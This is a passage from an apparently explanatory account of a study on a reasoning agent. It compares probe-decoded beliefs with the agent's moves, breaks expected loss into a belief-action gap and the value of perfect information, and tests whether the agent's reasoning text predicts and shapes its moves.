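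They then compared the value of each action with what the agent could have achieved if it had known the true state, and split the loss into two parts. The *belief-action gap* is the loss compared with the best action under the decoded belief. The *value of perfect information* is the further gain from knowing the state. For example, suppose an agent thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases. Treatment A cures only the first disease, B cures only the second, and C has a 70 percent chance of curing either. If the agent gives A, it expects a 50 percent chance of a cure, compared with 100 percent if it knew the disease. Of this loss of 50 percentage points, the belief-action gap is 20, because C would have raised the chance to 70 percent, and the value of perfect information is the remaining 30.

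| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with the decoded beliefs, although those beliefs had become vaguer. On states excluded from the probes' training data, the probes' top prediction was within one step of the agent's true position 96 percent of the time before reasoning and 61 percent afterwards. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, the belief-action gap after reasoning was still 0.288, so mistaken beliefs cannot explain the whole gap.

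Part of the gap comes from how Okcu and colleagues measured it. The softmax model assumes choices are partly random, so even an agent that followed it exactly would have a gap above zero. They also inferred the values separately before and after reasoning, and some of the improvement may come from differences between the two sets of values. A probe can show that information is present in the network without showing that the network uses it.

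The agent's reasoning was a better guide to its next move. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. The move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. These changes seldom reflected a corrected belief. In the cases where the researchers also questioned the model about its surroundings, the preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with any answer switching between right and wrong.

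Changing the reasoning text also changed the move. When one situation's prompt was combined with reasoning from another, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made in the prompt's situation. Steering the network's internal activity towards a particular move produced that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random change of the same size did.

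An observer could therefore predict this agent's moves much better by reading most of its reasoning and then making it answer than by working out the best move from its decoded beliefs and inferred values, which predicted fewer than half of them. But the first method requires access to the agent while it is reasoning, and leaves little time to act on the prediction.
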